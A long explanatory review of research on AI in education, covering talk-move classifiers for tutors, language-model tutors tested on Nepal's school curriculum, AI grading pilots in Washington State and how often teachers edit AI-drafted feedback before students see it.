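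F1 can also fall when the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 80% of presses for reasoning and wrongly flags 0.5% of other sentences. If 1.17% of sentences are presses for reasoning, as in TalkMoves, its F1 is 0.72. For a tutor who makes the move half as often, F1 drops to 0.60, because there are fewer correct detections and about as many false ones. This change in how often the move occurs is called label shift. Because of it, the people who most need encouragement to use a move tend to get the least reliable feedback on it.

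### Useful feedback from imperfect labels

Errors of this size do less damage to a trial than one might expect. If T is the true number of moves per hour, r is recall and f is the number of false detections per hour, then

measured rate = rT + f

If feedback increases T but does not change r or f, the measured percentage increase equals the true percentage increase times the classifier's precision. With a precision of 0.6, a measured rise of 15% would mean a true rise of 25%.

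Feedback could also change the classifier's errors. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to recommend "what questions do you have?" in place of "any questions?", and three of the tutors interviewed said they had made that switch. Neither question asks for mathematics, so neither should count as eliciting. If the classifier counts the new wording but not the old, one or two such questions an hour could produce the whole increase. Running the classifier on both wordings would show whether it treats them differently. The rise in learner reasoning makes this explanation less likely, since it comes from a different classifier applied to different speakers.

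Feedback to one tutor is harder to get right because it can't average over thousands of sessions. The trial's figures imply that the rate of eliciting varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 12 per hour, while the average effect was 1.4 per hour. Even with perfect labels, a tutor who improved by the average amount could not have detected the change by comparing two sessions.

Tutors made little use of the labels. Fourteen of the 17 recalled acting on the participation figures, which need no talk-move classifier, and 11 on GPT-4 Turbo's suggestions. Thirteen had never acted on the highlighted moments, the only part of the feedback that the classifiers had selected, and Schoolhouse.world later removed the highlights. The trial is good evidence that automated feedback can change how tutors talk, but not that showing them labelled moves does, because every tutor with feedback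 was assigned all the parts and their effects cannot be separated.

### What a school would need to check

Bernado and colleagues warn that their released classifiers may not be valid in settings unlike TalkMoves. A school could test this by having two people label some of its own lessons, then calculating the software's precision and recall for each move. The labelers would work from the recordings so that they also catch transcription errors. Checking only the sentences that the software flagged would be quicker, but it would not show which moves the software missed.

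This takes more work for rare moves. An average TalkMoves transcript has about 307 teacher sentences, of which three or four are presses for reasoning, so collecting 50 examples would take about 14 lessons. Even then, an estimated recall of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. A school with less time could check only the common moves and turn off feedback on the rest.

If the software does badly, local training data may help. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with eight billion parameters on 70% of their 64 lessons and reached an overall F1 of 0.81, including 0.88 for requests for a choral response. General models without fine-tuning scored below 0.35. However, the researchers tried only models from 2025 and did not test a classifier trained on American lessons.

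The school also has to decide whether it wants more of the behavior the software counts. A teacher who plans ten minutes of silent work should be able to exclude that time from the talk-time figure, and students can say whether the labels describe what they were doing. Sharma and colleagues would restrict such systems to voluntary reflection by teachers and keep them out of staff evaluation.

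## AI tutors and the school curriculum of Nepal

An AI tutor explains the subject itself, so its language, methods, examples and level all have to suit the student. A student in Nepal can use the same chatbot as a student in Ohio, but her textbook, currency and exams are different.

### Four models and seven measures

In *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on questions from Nepal's science and maths curriculum. The questions come from textbooks approved by the national Curriculum Development Centre and cover only Grades 5 to 10, although the paper's title mentions the K-10 curriculum. One asks for an explanation of photosynthesis using plants from the Terai, the country's southern lowlands. Another asks for the simple interest on a loan of 50,000 Nepali rupees.

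People who knew the curriculum marked each answer as a pass or a fail on seven measures. The table shows the percentage of passes.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what the question asks | 97.7 | 99.7 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Correct facts | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Clear, and suited to the grade | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 77.5 |
| Examples that fit Nepal | 97.8 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
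| Holds the student's interest | 99.1 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| No harmful content | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct solution | 98.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| Average | 97.6 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 90.8 |

The average makes the models look more dependable than they were because it gives equal weight to all seven measures, including the one that no model ever failed. If the raters applied every measure to every answer, between 9% and 18% of Claude's answers failed at least one. The share is 9% if all the other faults occurred in answers that were also unclear, and 18% if no answer had more than one fault.

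All four models solved problems better than they explained them. Kimi K2 reached the correct solution 95% of the time, but at least 17% of its answers were correct but unclear. Acharya and colleagues describe answers that skipped steps or used university vocabulary for Grade 5 concepts. They also describe Kimi K2 using US dollars, snow and Western holidays in its examples. Whether snow is a poor example is debatable, since it falls in Nepal's mountains, but a child in the Terai may never have seen any.

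The worst result was for Kimi K2's examples in Grade 5 maths, where only 61.29% passed. The paper does not give the number of questions, but 19 passes out of 31 would produce this figure. If there were 31 questions, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 56%. The paper also omits the number of raters, how often they agreed and, most importantly for working out what went wrong, the instruction the models received.

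### Four kinds of mismatch

Acharya and colleagues attribute the weak results to a "curriculum-alignment gap". The phrase covers at least four problems, which probably have different causes.

**Language of instruction.** Acharya and colleagues leave the question of how well the models teach in Nepali to future research. If the models did worse in Nepali, a shortage of training data would be the most likely reason. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) examines how much text in ten African languages appears in two large public training collections. One collection has 1.8 billion English documents, and some of the African languages have less than 0.01% of that amount. Further training two open models on tutoring conversations about these languages raised their scores by 1.8% to 15.5%, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. These tutors taught the languages rather than maths or science, but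 the gains are consistent with the idea that missing data had limited the models.

A fair test of a model's Nepali would also ask the same questions in English. *Arkios* (2026) presents a small English–Nepali model that answered 24.0% of 900 multiple-choice reading questions correctly in Nepali, about what guessing would achieve. That score alone would be a misleading measure of its Nepali, because the model could not reliably reply with the letter of an answer in either language and got only 23.6% right in English. Scoring the text of the answers instead raised the Nepali result to 30.6%.

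An AI tutor may use content or methods outside the syllabus. Suppose a class has learned to find the price of seven pens by first working out the price of one. A tutor that sets up an equation with an unknown x will get the right answer but may confuse a student who has not started algebra. None of the seven measures would reliably detect this problem, because the equation is a correct solution and facts pass if they match either the curriculum or the scientific consensus. A rater might fail the answer for clarity, but that would put it in the same category as jargon.

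Missing curriculum documents are the most likely cause here. The model's training data may have included some Nepali textbooks, but it cannot reliably identify what Grade 6 covers unless someone supplies the syllabus. Even the syllabus would not show what a particular teacher taught last week, a problem that also arose with AI grading in Washington State.

The study measures the use of unfamiliar examples more directly, though its strict rule fails generic examples as well as Western ones. Failures ranged from 2.2% for GPT-4o to 19.9% for Kimi K2. If all the models received the same instruction, the gap must come from the models, and training data is an obvious possible cause. But some of the questions already mentioned rupees or the Terai, so a model could pass on those by keeping to the details it was given, without knowing much about Nepal.

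Naming the students' country in an instruction does not always make a model adapt material to it correctly. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) had Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 60 English maths problems into seven languages and adapt them to the students' country. The instruction named both the language and the country. For Bengali-speaking students in India, the models still used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 references to currency, probably because their training had linked Bengali to Bangladesh. For Hindi, they always used Indian rupees. In Urdu and Sindhi versions of another problem, the models changed an Easter egg hunt into an egg-finding competition at Eid, which is not an Eid tradition.

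Some failures of this kind show up only across many answers. Suchdev and Lovato measured the variety of names in the problems by their entropy, which is log₂ n when n names are equally common. Adaptation reduced the entropy by an average of 2.64 bits, equivalent to cutting a pool of equally common names to about a sixth of its size. Raters who judge one answer at a time would miss this. Acharya and colleagues give buying momos (dumplings) in Kathmandu as an example that fits Nepal, but if a tutor used that setting for every problem, such raters could still approve each one.

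Naming the country also had little effect when models answered survey questions about AI. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of 278,383 teachers. Telling a model to answer as a teacher from a particular country brought its answers only slightly closer to those of teachers there. Predicting opinions is a different task from tutoring, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding "in Nepal" to an instruction is enough.

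Acharya and colleagues argue that the models do worse with younger students because they cannot simplify enough. In maths, the average over all models and measures was lowest in Grade 5 (89.9%) and highest in Grade 9 (96.5%). Science had no such trend, with its best result in Grade 6 and its worst in Grade 7. The maths averages also include measures other than clarity, so Kimi K2's foreign examples account for part of the low Grade 5 result. Grade-by-grade scores for clarity alone would be better evidence, but that measure combines suitability for the grade with logical structure.

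The first thing to check is whether the models' instructions included the student's grade, which the paper does not report. Without the grade, a model has to infer from the question that the student is ten years old. If the instructions did include it, the way developers trained the models becomes the more likely explanation.

### Do unfamiliar examples harm learning?

Acharya and colleagues argue that foreign examples give students extra mental work and make them feel that school is not for them. No students took part in the study, so this is a prediction based on theories of learning.

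The evidence from students is mixed. Ntumi and colleagues (2026) gave 160 students in Ghanaian public schools maths word problems with either familiar or unfamiliar settings. Average scores were 7.21 on the familiar problems and 5.83 on the unfamiliar ones, a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for such a small change. The study was quasi-experimental, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Familiar settings also helped more when students had stronger language skills, which makes sense if a child has to understand the wording before the setting can help.

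*Task Characteristics Associated with Mathematical Word Problem-Solving Performance Among Elementary School-Aged Children* (Vessonen, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2024) combined 69 studies and found no general link between a familiar story and solving the problem correctly. Other features did matter, such as irrelevant information and the number of operations needed. This is a good reason not to expect everywhere an effect as large as the one in Ghana. It does not rule out harm from very foreign examples, because an ordinary textbook story is probably less strange to the children who read it than an egg hunt is to a child in Karachi.

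Both papers also concern how well children solve the problems they are given. A student might struggle with a question about baseball and still learn as much about averages as her classmates. To test whether foreign examples reduce learning, researchers could randomly assign students to local or foreign examples from the same tutor, then give everyone the same new problems a few weeks later.

### Trials that measured learning

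AI tutoring has improved test scores in at least one large trial in a low-income country. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini for about half their maths lessons over eight weeks, while the others had their usual lessons. An outside organisation wrote tests based on the curriculum and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

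Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate. Students who were already good at maths benefited more. If the trend was a straight line, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06.

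This is compatible with the advice from Nepal to use AI tutors only alongside teachers. In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers matched each lesson to the curriculum and wrote the opening prompts, having learned in training how to include the grade and country. Students worked with Gemini in pairs, and then the teacher led a class discussion. The teachers were therefore already dealing with several of the mismatches above. Since the trial did not vary any of these steps, it cannot show how much each one contributed or what Gemini would have achieved without them.

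The students' accounts also worked only in Guided Learning, a mode meant to lead students towards an answer, so they were not using an ordinary chatbot. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76.4% of its messages and gave a solution outright in 2.1%. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, warn that trials of customised or supervised systems reveal less about the chatbots students normally use. One of their examples is a Nigerian programme in which teachers guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot.

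Students worked more independently in an earlier trial in Ghana, described in *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), where teachers were present mainly to solve technical problems. Students in five schools used a maths tutor called Rori during study hall for two half-hour sessions a week, while those in six other schools had only their regular maths instruction. Any benefit could therefore come partly from the extra hour of maths practice each week.

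### Giving the model local textbooks

If a model lacks the syllabus, the obvious remedy is to supply it. A whole shelf of textbooks is usually too much to include with every question, so developers use retrieval-augmented generation, which works in four steps:

1. Software splits the textbooks into short passages.
2. It converts each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers).
3. When a student asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest embeddings.
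4. It adds those passages to the instruction, and the model answers with them in view.

*Gurukul AI* (2026) describes a system that retrieves passages of about 4,000 characters from India's national textbooks. Its developers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on material based on the same books. Retrieval has an advantage over fine-tuning when a ministry revises its syllabus. *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* (2025) points out that developers can replace the documents without retraining the model.

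Retrieval should help most with content and methods. If the software finds a textbook page that solves a problem by first working out the price of one pen, the model can follow that method. The textbook's examples and vocabulary may help with the other mismatches. But a passage can be close in meaning to the question and still be wrong for the grade. Photosynthesis may come up in several years' books, so a Grade 6 question could return a Grade 9 explanation unless the search is limited to the right book. The model would also pick up any outdated material in the textbooks, and Acharya and colleagues list outdated syllabi among Nepal's problems.

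They recommend fine-tuning on Nepali textbooks and call it "the only viable path" to examples that fit the country. But in their own results GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, already passed 97.8% of the time on this measure, which makes that claim hard to accept. They tested neither fine-tuning nor retrieval. It would be fairly cheap to run their questions again with and without the student's grade and country, with and without textbook passages, and in both English and Nepali. Seeing which failures disappeared with each change would reveal much more about the causes than the present scores do.

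### What teachers changed in Karnataka and Cameroon

*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) studied retrieval from textbooks on a larger scale, for lesson plans rather than tutoring. The system covered four subjects in Grades 5 to 10 in the Indian state of Karnataka, and 1,043 teachers took part. A language model drafted plans from the textbooks, 23 curators reviewed them, and teachers then adapted them for their own classes. The developers also built in the five-phase sequence that the state requires lesson plans to follow.

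The English plans were reliable, but the Kannada translations needed extensive editing, even though the developers had fine-tuned a translation model for education. This is consistent with textbooks helping with content but doing little for a model's command of a language. Comparing the plans with others drafted without the textbooks would show how much retrieval contributed. Teachers spent less time planning and reported less stress, which is useful but does not show that their students learned more.

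In Cameroon, by contrast, the language problem had little to do with training data. Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs*, tested a training chatbot with 47 primary school teachers. Facilitators had prepared its lessons with help from language models, but only in English, and some French-speaking colleagues could not follow them. About 40% of the teachers surveyed were more comfortable in French. Translating the lessons would have been comparatively easy, because language models are trained on plenty of French.

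The teachers rated the chatbot slightly easier to use than an online form. In interviews, which also covered AI tools in general, one teacher described looking up "inclusive education" and expecting advice about children with disabilities. The tool focused on issues such as transgender inclusion, which the teacher felt was "imposing another culture". A more specific question might have produced the advice the teacher wanted. Many of the others said they reworded their questions when an answer was unclear or did not fit local conditions. They worried that people new to AI would accept answers that looked right but did not suit their classrooms. Students may be at greater risk than teachers, since they are still learning the topic and have less to judge an answer against.

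## AI grading in Washington State classrooms

When teachers in Washington State tried an AI grading tool on their own students' work, some of its feedback conflicted with what they had taught, asked for or considered suitable. These conflicts are classroom mismatches. Fitting feedback to a class should be easier with a grading tool than with an AI tutor, because the teacher gives the grading tool the assignment and usually a rubric, while a tutor has no information about last week's lessons unless somebody supplies it. However, a better rubric would remove only some of the mismatches.

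### The Colleague AI pilot

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 19 teachers used an AI grading tool from the vendor Colleague AI in spring 2025. They taught maths, science, programming, Spanish, English and other subjects at schools around Puget Sound. Colleague AI staff also helped to test models on the Massachusetts state answers.

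Each teacher set an assignment that suited the class and either wrote a rubric or had the platform draft one. After a student submitted work, the teacher or the student could have a language model score it against the rubric and write comments. Teachers decided whether students could see the comments and resubmit, and they set the final grade. The pilot produced 58 assessments in 33 classrooms, with 936 pieces of student work.

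Thirteen of the 19 teachers returned a survey. Of these, 57% found the feedback clear and actionable for students, teachers or both. Another 42% did not find it useful, with 24% calling it vague or unhelpful and 18% calling it incorrect or misleading. The percentages do not match whole numbers of teachers because some teachers reported on several classes and the researchers weighted each teacher equally.

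Thirteen answers are weak evidence about teachers in general. Even for a random sample of that size, the true share who found the feedback clear and actionable could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The six teachers who did not answer could also have changed the result, to 39% if they had all disliked the feedback or 71% if they had all liked it. The teachers were also volunteers, and *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same pilot, reports that the project paid them for their time and held weekly meetings to help them. An ordinary school might benefit less from the tool.

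Most of the researchers have links to the product. The senior author, Min Sun, is a professor at the University of Washington and the company's co-founder and chief executive, according to the ASU+GSV Summit conference profile *Min Sun*. The paper lists only the university post. Colleague AI's team page includes five of the other six authors, among them a second co-founder and the head of product and research. These links give more reason to doubt the praise than the teachers' criticisms, which are probably the most trustworthy part of the study.

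*Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,891 teachers in 12 Washington districts had used the platform by December 2025, mostly to plan lessons. Students whose teachers used the platform more had slightly higher reading scores, but because so much of that use was lesson planning, this result provides almost no evidence about grading. The company upgraded its AI grading in early 2026, and the researchers had not yet evaluated the new version.

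### Errors, missing information and unwritten norms

The teachers liked the written comments better than the scores. On a marine biology teacher's 10-point assignment, the tool marked some students out of 10 and others out of 20. In engineering, it "took points off for things not in the rubric" and used standards "outside of the students' current skill level". Another teacher's students asked whether their grades were accurate, because the comments were so positive and the scores so low.

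These complaints probably have different causes. In the earlier notation, x here is the student's work, the assignment and the rubric, and y is the right judgement. In a plain error, the system gets y wrong even though x contains enough to work it out. With missing information, y depends on a fact the system never received, such as what the class has covered. An unwritten norm is a standard the teacher applies but hasn't put into words, such as how kind a comment on failing work should be.

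| What teachers reported | Likely cause | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Scores out of 20 on a 10-point assignment | Plain error | Software that enforces the maximum |
| Points off for things not in the rubric | Plain error, if the rubric was complete | A rubric line cited for every deduction |
| Standards beyond students' current skill | Missing information | A list of what the class has covered |
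| Warm comments beside low scores | Unwritten norm, or a wrong score | A teacher who checks the score and sets the tone |
| Too many comments at once | Unwritten norm | A limit that the teacher chooses |
| Comments unlike the teacher's own | Unwritten norm | Examples of the teacher's comments, then editing |

Tian and colleagues did not sort the complaints this way, and the quotations are too short to show how every complaint should be classified. For example, if the engineering rubric asked only for "good design", deducting points for untidy wiring might be a fair way to apply it.

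It is also unclear how common each problem was. Liu and colleagues report that many teachers found the scores inconsistent or out of line with their rubrics, but their tally of teachers' remarks has only two entries for inconsistent grading, compared with 29 for trouble setting up assessments. They also report that trust in the scores was lowest in maths and computer science, while English and Spanish teachers were the most positive.

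### Plain errors

Ordinary software can fix the wrong point totals without judgement by holding the maximum at 10 and rejecting any score on another scale. Without that check, a mark of 8 could mean 80% for one student and 40% for another.

Deductions for things outside the rubric are harder to prevent, because the model has to keep the criteria separate. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) examined 3,041 answers by computing students at a Spanish university, graded by their instructor and by three language models. The models scored accuracy, reasoning and terminology separately, but these scores were highly correlated (0.82 to 0.99). If a model bases all three scores on one overall impression, a fault that no criterion mentions could lower them all. However, strong students may be strong on all three criteria. The instructor gave each answer only a single grade, so it is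 unknown how closely human scores on the three criteria would have correlated.

An AI grader and a human grader can give different marks without either being wrong. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) includes a calculus answer that got 2 points from a teaching assistant and 5 from an AI grader. The student had found one of the two critical points and had not given the maximum value. The teaching assistant's rubric put several kinds of partial understanding into one low category, while the AI's rubric gave credit for each step separately. Both marks were defensible. An instructor who wanted the AI to give a 2 would need to change its rubric rather than use a more accurate model.

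*AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) found that AI scores could not replace teachers' grades, even when both used the same rubric. The AI's feedback was more reliable on descriptive parts of a report than on equations, graphs, units and uncertainties, so a teacher with limited time would do best to check the feedback on these technical parts.

### What the class has covered

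A German study makes it easier to distinguish missing information from error, because its feedback contained few errors. *Partnering with AI* (Scholz, Singla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps secondary-school students write Python programs. The system received the task, the student's code, any question the student asked, and whether the student was weak or strong. Ten AI checkers compared each reply with a set of teaching principles, and at least seven had to approve it before the student could see it.

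The researchers invented the students' requests and showed eight computer science teachers 60 of them with the system's replies. The teachers judged 55 replies correct and the other five partly correct. They still wanted different feedback at different points in a course. One said that it "totally depends on where you are in your lesson", and another would answer a certain question only if the class had already discussed the topic. More AI checkers would not have solved this, because they had no information about the lesson either.

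The engineering complaint from Washington looks similar. Colleague AI lets teachers tie a rubric to state or national standards, but these usually describe what students should be able to do by the end of a year or course, so they do not show how far a class has progressed by October.

A teacher could supply much of this in a sentence, such as "The class has learned loops but not recursion." Neither study tested whether that would work. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which evaluates AI feedback on statistics exam questions, suggests giving the model the course materials, but this is also untested. Using the materials would save the teacher some typing and would help most in a course that follows its plan.

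Course materials can also cause grading mistakes. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), the grading questions for engineering work followed the method taught in lectures, and 13.2% of the grading mistakes involved valid methods that the questions didn't cover. An AI grader should therefore use a list of covered topics to decide what knowledge its comments can rely on, but still give credit for correct answers that go beyond the list.

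Even feedback on a topic the class has covered may be too advanced for some students to use. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) covers 6,693 submissions from 215 students. Students who received hints in ordinary language completed more exercises. Test cases, which are inputs meant to expose a fault in a program, had only a weak effect overall. About a third of them were invalid, but even the valid ones did not reduce the number of further submissions. The study suggests that beginners did not yet have the debugging skills to use them.

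### Strictness, detail and tone

Teachers can disagree about feedback that is correct and relevant to the lesson. In the German study, two teachers who saw the same replies disagreed about whether "stack overflow", the name of a common programming error, was too technical for students. Another pair disagreed about whether a hint should reveal a missing calculation. No single default could satisfy both teachers in either pair.

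In *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces*, Riahi, Patukale and colleagues (2026) asked 25 middle- and high-school teachers to compare AI feedback with their own. At workshops in North Carolina, the teachers used the MagicSchool platform to generate a rubric for a programming exercise. They then applied the rubric to a sample program, first by themselves and then with the platform's chatbot.

Several teachers thought the AI was harsher than they would have been, but also more detailed than their own feedback, which was sometimes brief or little more than a number. They valued the detail, particularly for large classes, but some feared that strict marks would discourage students and wanted to adjust the strictness themselves. Another complaint, much like those from Washington, was that the AI had treated an optional feature as a main criterion.

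These are impressions from one sample program, and no students received the feedback. Nine of the 25 teachers had never taught computer science. The averages in the final survey suggest that only 16 teachers answered it.

An AI grader's strictness depends partly on the model. On Zhao and colleagues' ten-point scale, DeepSeek's model scored answers an average of 0.55 points below the instructor, Qwen's scored them 1.28 points above, and Google's Gemini came within 0.06 points. The models' comments were more alike. When the instructor had given an answer 2 points or fewer, 47% to 57% of the models' comments included praise, compared with 22.6% of the instructor's. The same system can therefore give a low score and a warm comment without either being an error. The student may still be misled, because praise from a teacher usually means the work was at least fairly good.

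How much this matters depends on the comment's purpose. On these weakest answers, 60% to 77% of the models' comments suggested an improvement, but only 3.3% of the instructor's did. Students might prefer the model's comment when revising a draft but learn more from the instructor's when trying to understand a final grade. In Washington, 56% of the surveyed teachers used the tool for in-class practice, where a generous tone probably does less harm.

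The instructor also pointed out misunderstandings in 31.5% of comments on the weakest answers, while the models did so in 5% to 7%. Failing to point out misunderstandings would be a more serious weakness than excess warmth. But Zhao and colleagues found these remarks by searching for words such as "incorrect", so they may have missed corrections that the models phrased tactfully.

### Feedback in a live programming course

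Teachers' opinions do not show whether students do better work after one kind of comment than another. In the Washington pilot, an average of 8.7% of students submitted work more than once, and the researchers did not compare those students' versions.

Programming is easier to study because software can test each new attempt. In *It's Complicated*, Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026) followed an online web-development course from September 2025 to June 2026. The course used three OpenAI models in turn, ending with GPT-5.5, and offered two kinds of message throughout. Single-issue messages gave a guided hint about one problem, while diagnostic messages covered the problems more broadly but gave less help with the solution.

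In several comparisons, but not all, students who received a message after a wrong first attempt did better on their next attempt. In the first two of the three periods, they also needed fewer attempts on exercises they solved within half an hour. The messages did not clearly affect whether students eventually solved an exercise, which most did anyway. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), an earlier comparison by the same team, also found that the format of the feedback did not affect the solution rate.

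When a message was 205 characters (about 35 words) longer, the odds that the student's next attempt would be correct were roughly half as high. A student with a 50% chance of success after a shorter message would have about a 32% chance after the longer one. But the models may have written more about worse code, and nobody tested a shortened version of the same message.

The evidence only partly supports the Washington teacher who wanted to limit feedback to "just a few things." There is some reason to keep messages short, but not to restrict them to one problem. Among messages of similar length and reading difficulty, students needed fewer further attempts after diagnostic messages than after single-issue ones in all three periods.

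The course also included a final project, in which students usually worked without AI messages. Students who had received AI feedback earlier in that part of the course solved 95.6% of the project's exercises, compared with 98.1% for those who had not. Students chose whether to receive feedback during this period, and those who did may have solved fewer exercises because they found the course harder, not because the feedback had made them dependent on help. They were already using more attempts on project exercises that they had started before their first message (a median of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for students who never received one).

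### What instructions can and cannot settle

Some norms are easy to write down once a teacher notices them. A tenth-grade English teacher in Washington pasted the AI's comments into the platform's chat and asked for one paragraph "in teacher voice". A teacher could also ask for no more than three comments, or for a plain statement of whether the work meets the standard.

Telling an AI grader to be strict is risky. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested AI graders on a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. With the best combination of model and instructions, the AI's marks differed from the human marks by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61 points. But a short instruction to be a strict grader moved the marks of 14 of 17 open models at least 8 points away from the human marks, and three of them stopped grading.

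Two sentences about withholding credit caused the damage, not the stern tone. One of them, "never give partial credit", was enough on its own to make two of three models stop grading. A teacher who finds an AI grader too generous might easily write something similar. A test of the instruction on a few pieces of work she has already marked would reveal a failure this large.

Fine-tuning five small models on about 3,900 graded examples made them almost insensitive to harsh instructions. The whole Washington pilot collected only about a quarter as much student work, so few teachers could do this fine-tuning on their own.

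Other norms are difficult to write down in advance because teachers discover them only when they have to grade a piece of work that depends on them. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) points out that grading proofs relies on conventions that instructors often leave implicit. A grader may have to decide, for instance, whether a student can skip a step that the class has done many times. Teachers make similar decisions when a student finds an unexpected method, or when a weak essay is a big improvement on the student's last one. They can add a rule afterwards, but somebody has to decide the first case without one.

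A better model should make fewer plain errors, but it would still need the missing information and the teacher's view of what suits the class. Teachers therefore need to be able to change what the AI produces. In Riahi and colleagues' survey, teachers gave their lowest rating, 2.75 out of 5, to how easily they could add, remove or revise rubric criteria.

An eleventh-grade science teacher in the Washington pilot asked a class whether AI could grade all their work, and every student said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, though they liked the idea of having AI check their work before they handed it in. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than the teacher's own.

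## Whether teachers correct AI feedback before students see it

The usual safeguard against biased or unsuitable AI feedback is a teacher who reads it before students do. Common Sense Media advises teachers to check everything an AI assistant writes for accuracy, bias and appropriateness before using it. Liu and colleagues report that teachers in the Washington pilot often ignored or adjusted the AI's scores. But those teachers had volunteered to help test the tool, and records from another platform suggest that most AI comments reach students unedited.

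### 1,349 drafts in Tutoria

Tutoria is a feedback platform that teachers in Brazil use with Moodle and Google Classroom. A teacher reads a student's short answer and marks all or part of it as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A language model then drafts a comment from the question, the answer and the teacher's mark. The teacher can send the draft, edit it or write something else.

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,349 AI-generated drafts with the messages 117 teachers sent. The data came from both controlled studies and ordinary classes, in subjects including high-school chemistry and university computer science.

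Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft, while the most active tenth changed about two-thirds or more of theirs. Borchers and colleagues cite *Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that teachers often forward AI feedback almost unchanged, but the two studies share some researchers.

Some teachers may have made no edits simply because they handled few drafts. Teachers handled an average of 11.5 drafts each, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few teachers handled a great many and most probably handled only a few. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts in the long run has a 47% chance of editing none of the first three. The few teachers with many drafts could also have largely determined the 77.8% figure.

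### What the edits changed

The drafts that teachers edited were longer to begin with, averaging 48 words compared with 42 for the others. Editing cut them to 41.

Borchers and colleagues also sorted the messages by type, counting exact duplicates once. "High-information" feedback explains something or suggests a strategy. "Corrective" feedback tells the student whether the answer is right, or gives the right answer, with little explanation. Among the drafts that teachers changed, editing reduced the high-information share from 60% to 48%. The corrective share rose from 40% to 44%, and the share of bare praise or criticism rose from 0% to 7%. The drop in high-information feedback is therefore clearer than the rise in corrective feedback. Even the evidence for that drop is modest (p = .033), because the test treats messages as independent when one teacher may have written many of them.

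The edited messages stayed close in meaning to the drafts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between their embeddings. Borchers and colleagues infer that teachers mostly condensed the feedback rather than correcting it. But embeddings can miss a reversal in meaning, since "your answer is correct" and "your answer is incorrect" have nearly the same wording. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct statement with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another rewrote an English comment in Portuguese, and a third added a warning about possible plagiarism.

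Nobody measured whether students learned more from the edited messages. A shorter comment may be easier to act on, but a student who didn't understand the topic may have needed the explanation the teacher removed.

### Predicting which drafts teachers will edit

If software could identify the feedback drafts most in need of attention, teachers could concentrate on those. Borchers and colleagues trained three types of model to predict edits from the draft's text alone, then tested them on teachers whose data they had not used in training. The best model had an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

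The 95% interval for that figure is 0.54 to 0.77. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.39, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.42. The researchers calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the teachers in the test group. The kappa estimate is close to the top of its interval, which suggests that the result depends on a few teachers with many drafts and that the model does much worse in samples without them.

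More data would narrow the interval, but the model would still be predicting which comments teachers edit rather than which comments are faulty. If teachers routinely send a certain kind of biased comment unedited, a model trained on their behaviour will learn that such comments need no attention.

### Good drafts, lack of time or too much trust

The acceptance rate alone cannot show how well teachers review. Let e be the share of drafts that need changing, c the share of those that teachers change, and u the share of good drafts that they change anyway. Then

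share edited = e × c + (1 − e) × u

In Tutoria, teachers edited 22.2% of feedback drafts, but this doesn't show what share of the faulty drafts they corrected. Even if they edited only faulty drafts, they could have fixed all of them, if 22.2% of drafts had faults, or only 37% of them, if 60% did.

The drafts may have been fairly good, because the answers were short and the teacher had already judged them before the model wrote anything, which removed one source of error. A tool that also decides whether an answer is right will make mistakes that Tutoria's model had less opportunity to make, so a high acceptance rate would be more worrying for such a tool.

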